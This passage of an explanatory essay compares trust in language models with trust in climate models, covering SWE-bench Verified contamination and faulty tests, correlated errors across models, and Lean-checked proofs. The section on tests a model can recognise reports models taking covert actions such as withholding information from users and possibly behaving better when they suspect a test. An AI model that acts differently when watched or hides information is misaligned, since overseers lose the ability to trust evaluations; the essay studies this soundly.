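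### Answers seen in training

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, has 500 tasks based on bugs that programmers reported and fixed in 12 public software projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its repaired code passes tests it wasn't given. But the original fixes are also public, so the model may have been trained on them.

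OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI does not say what share of the tasks the models had seen.

Testing a language model on tasks it saw in training resembles double counting in climate science, where modellers treat a match to their tuning data as confirmation. The problem is worse in one respect, because a climate centre usually knows which observations it used for tuning, while a company that trains on much of the public internet may not know which test answers were in its training data. Suppose a model always solves tasks it has seen. It could score 80 per cent because it has seen none of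 the tasks and can solve 80 per cent of new ones, or because it has seen half of them and can solve only 60 per cent of new ones.

The audit also found faults in the tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that were not in the task description.

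There are about 82 of these faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84 per cent, so a much higher score would be suspicious. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

Faulty tests lower a model's score and remembered answers raise it, so the two errors can partly cancel, as errors did in the heated rod program. They can also interact, because a model may pass a faulty test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly require, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

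OpenAI no longer reports scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. As with a tuned climate model, the remedy is to test a language model on data that its makers could not have used. This is much easier for language models, because programmers can write new tasks in weeks and keep them private, while climate modellers have to wait decades for new warming.

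### Models that make the same mistakes

Someone who doubts one language model's answer can compare it with answers from several others. But with climate models, correlated errors can mean that thirty models provide only as much independent evidence as two or three.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. The average was 42 per cent on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second, compared with 13 and 33 per cent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company tended to agree more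 often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong answers attracts 70 per cent of mistakes and the others attract 15 per cent each, two people who answer independently and both get the question wrong will choose the same answer about 54 per cent of the time. If the answer key is wrong, good models may also be marked wrong together for giving the right answer. The figures therefore do not show how much of the agreement comes from shared training data or methods. But the cause matters little to someone who wants to take a vote among models, because the vote fails whenever most of them choose the same wrong answer.

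*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested such a vote among 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors were independent, a majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. In the test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The study covers only one country's law, so the figures may differ elsewhere. Even a unanimous answer can be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly, and on some of them every model chose the same wrong answer.

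Shared errors also distort evaluations when one language model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Climate scientists' tests of weighting methods against a simulated world have the same weakness.

One advantage of language models is that anyone with a large set of solved problems can measure how correlated different models' errors are, and therefore how much consulting a second model adds. This is impossible for climate projections for 2100.

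### Tests that a model can recognise

The climate model HadCM3 computes in the same way whether scientists are testing it or using it for a projection, although they may have tuned it to do well on a test. Programmers can also write software that behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A language model can come to behave differently during tests without anyone writing such a rule, because tests often differ from ordinary requests in wording and content, and training can make the model respond to those differences.

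In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models to avoid "covert actions", such as withholding relevant information from users. In tests of OpenAI's o3, the training reduced the rate of these actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

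A test is less severe if the model can recognise it as a test. Suppose a model treats 95 per cent of test cases as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it treats as real. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.5 per cent of test cases. Running more tests of the same kind would only make that 0.5 per cent estimate more precise.

The classifier that detected snow instead of wolves had a related fault, but its developers could have exposed it with pictures of huskies in snow. Testers of a language model also need cases that the model treats the same way as real use, and they may not know which differences it responds to. Experience with simulation offers little help here, because climate modellers have never had to ask whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

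### Repeated tests and a look inside

Language models can nevertheless undergo far more tests than a climate projection can. The first leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used contains about 4.2 million answers. A firm that wants a model to sort customer letters can try it on ten thousand old letters that its staff have already sorted. The firm then knows the error rate for its own task, without needing a theory of how the model works. The old letters are also much like new ones, so the model is less likely to treat them as a test.

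Testing a language model on ten thousand trials of a task provides the kind of evidence that justifies trust in daily weather forecasts, and it has the same limits. A firm that starts using the model for a different task, such as drafting legal replies, needs new tests, and even ten thousand trials can miss rare but serious errors.

Researchers can also examine and change a language model's internals, as David Bau's group did with the units that produced trees in an image generator. If they could find an internal pattern that differs between tests and ordinary requests, they could alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changed. Climate modellers can experiment on their models in this way, though not on the Earth itself, and they already know what the parts of their models represent.

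### Proofs that a computer can check

People can accept some of a language model's outputs without trusting the model much, because they can check them by other means. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. If a model writes a proof in the programming language Lean, a computer can check that each step follows from the rules and the earlier steps. The proof may be too long for a person to read and check, so readers still have to trust a computation. But people also use the same checker for other proofs, and it does not matter how the model found this one.

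OpenAI has released both checked and unchecked proofs. Every argument in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had a Lean version. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, which an unreleased model had largely produced. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

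The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two more relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with detecting the error. After one day, the low count of three withdrawals out of 722 is as hard to interpret as the low defect counts in climate codes.

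For results without a Lean version, readers must rely on experts who have checked the argument, or on the model's record. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Readers need to know the failures as well as the successes to judge the model's record, as they do with numerical methods. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, and the model failed to solve thousands of them.

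Lean can accept the translation of a proof even when the original proof is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot used the correct factors in its translation and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

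Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of a proof about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI had announced in September. One lemma in the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

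This resembles the gap between verification and validation. Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but a person still has to check that the code states the theorem mathematicians care about. That is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is much shorter. But checking the statement does not help anyone understand why the theorem is true. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read one of the October papers and found it unintelligible.

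Few of the things people ask of language models can be checked as well as a proof in Lean. Programs come fairly close, because people can run them on test cases, but the audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that such tests are often faulty. If a language model summarises the research on sea-level rise, a reader can look up its sources and check whether HadCM3 projected 0.44 metres, but Lean cannot certify that the sea will rise by that much.
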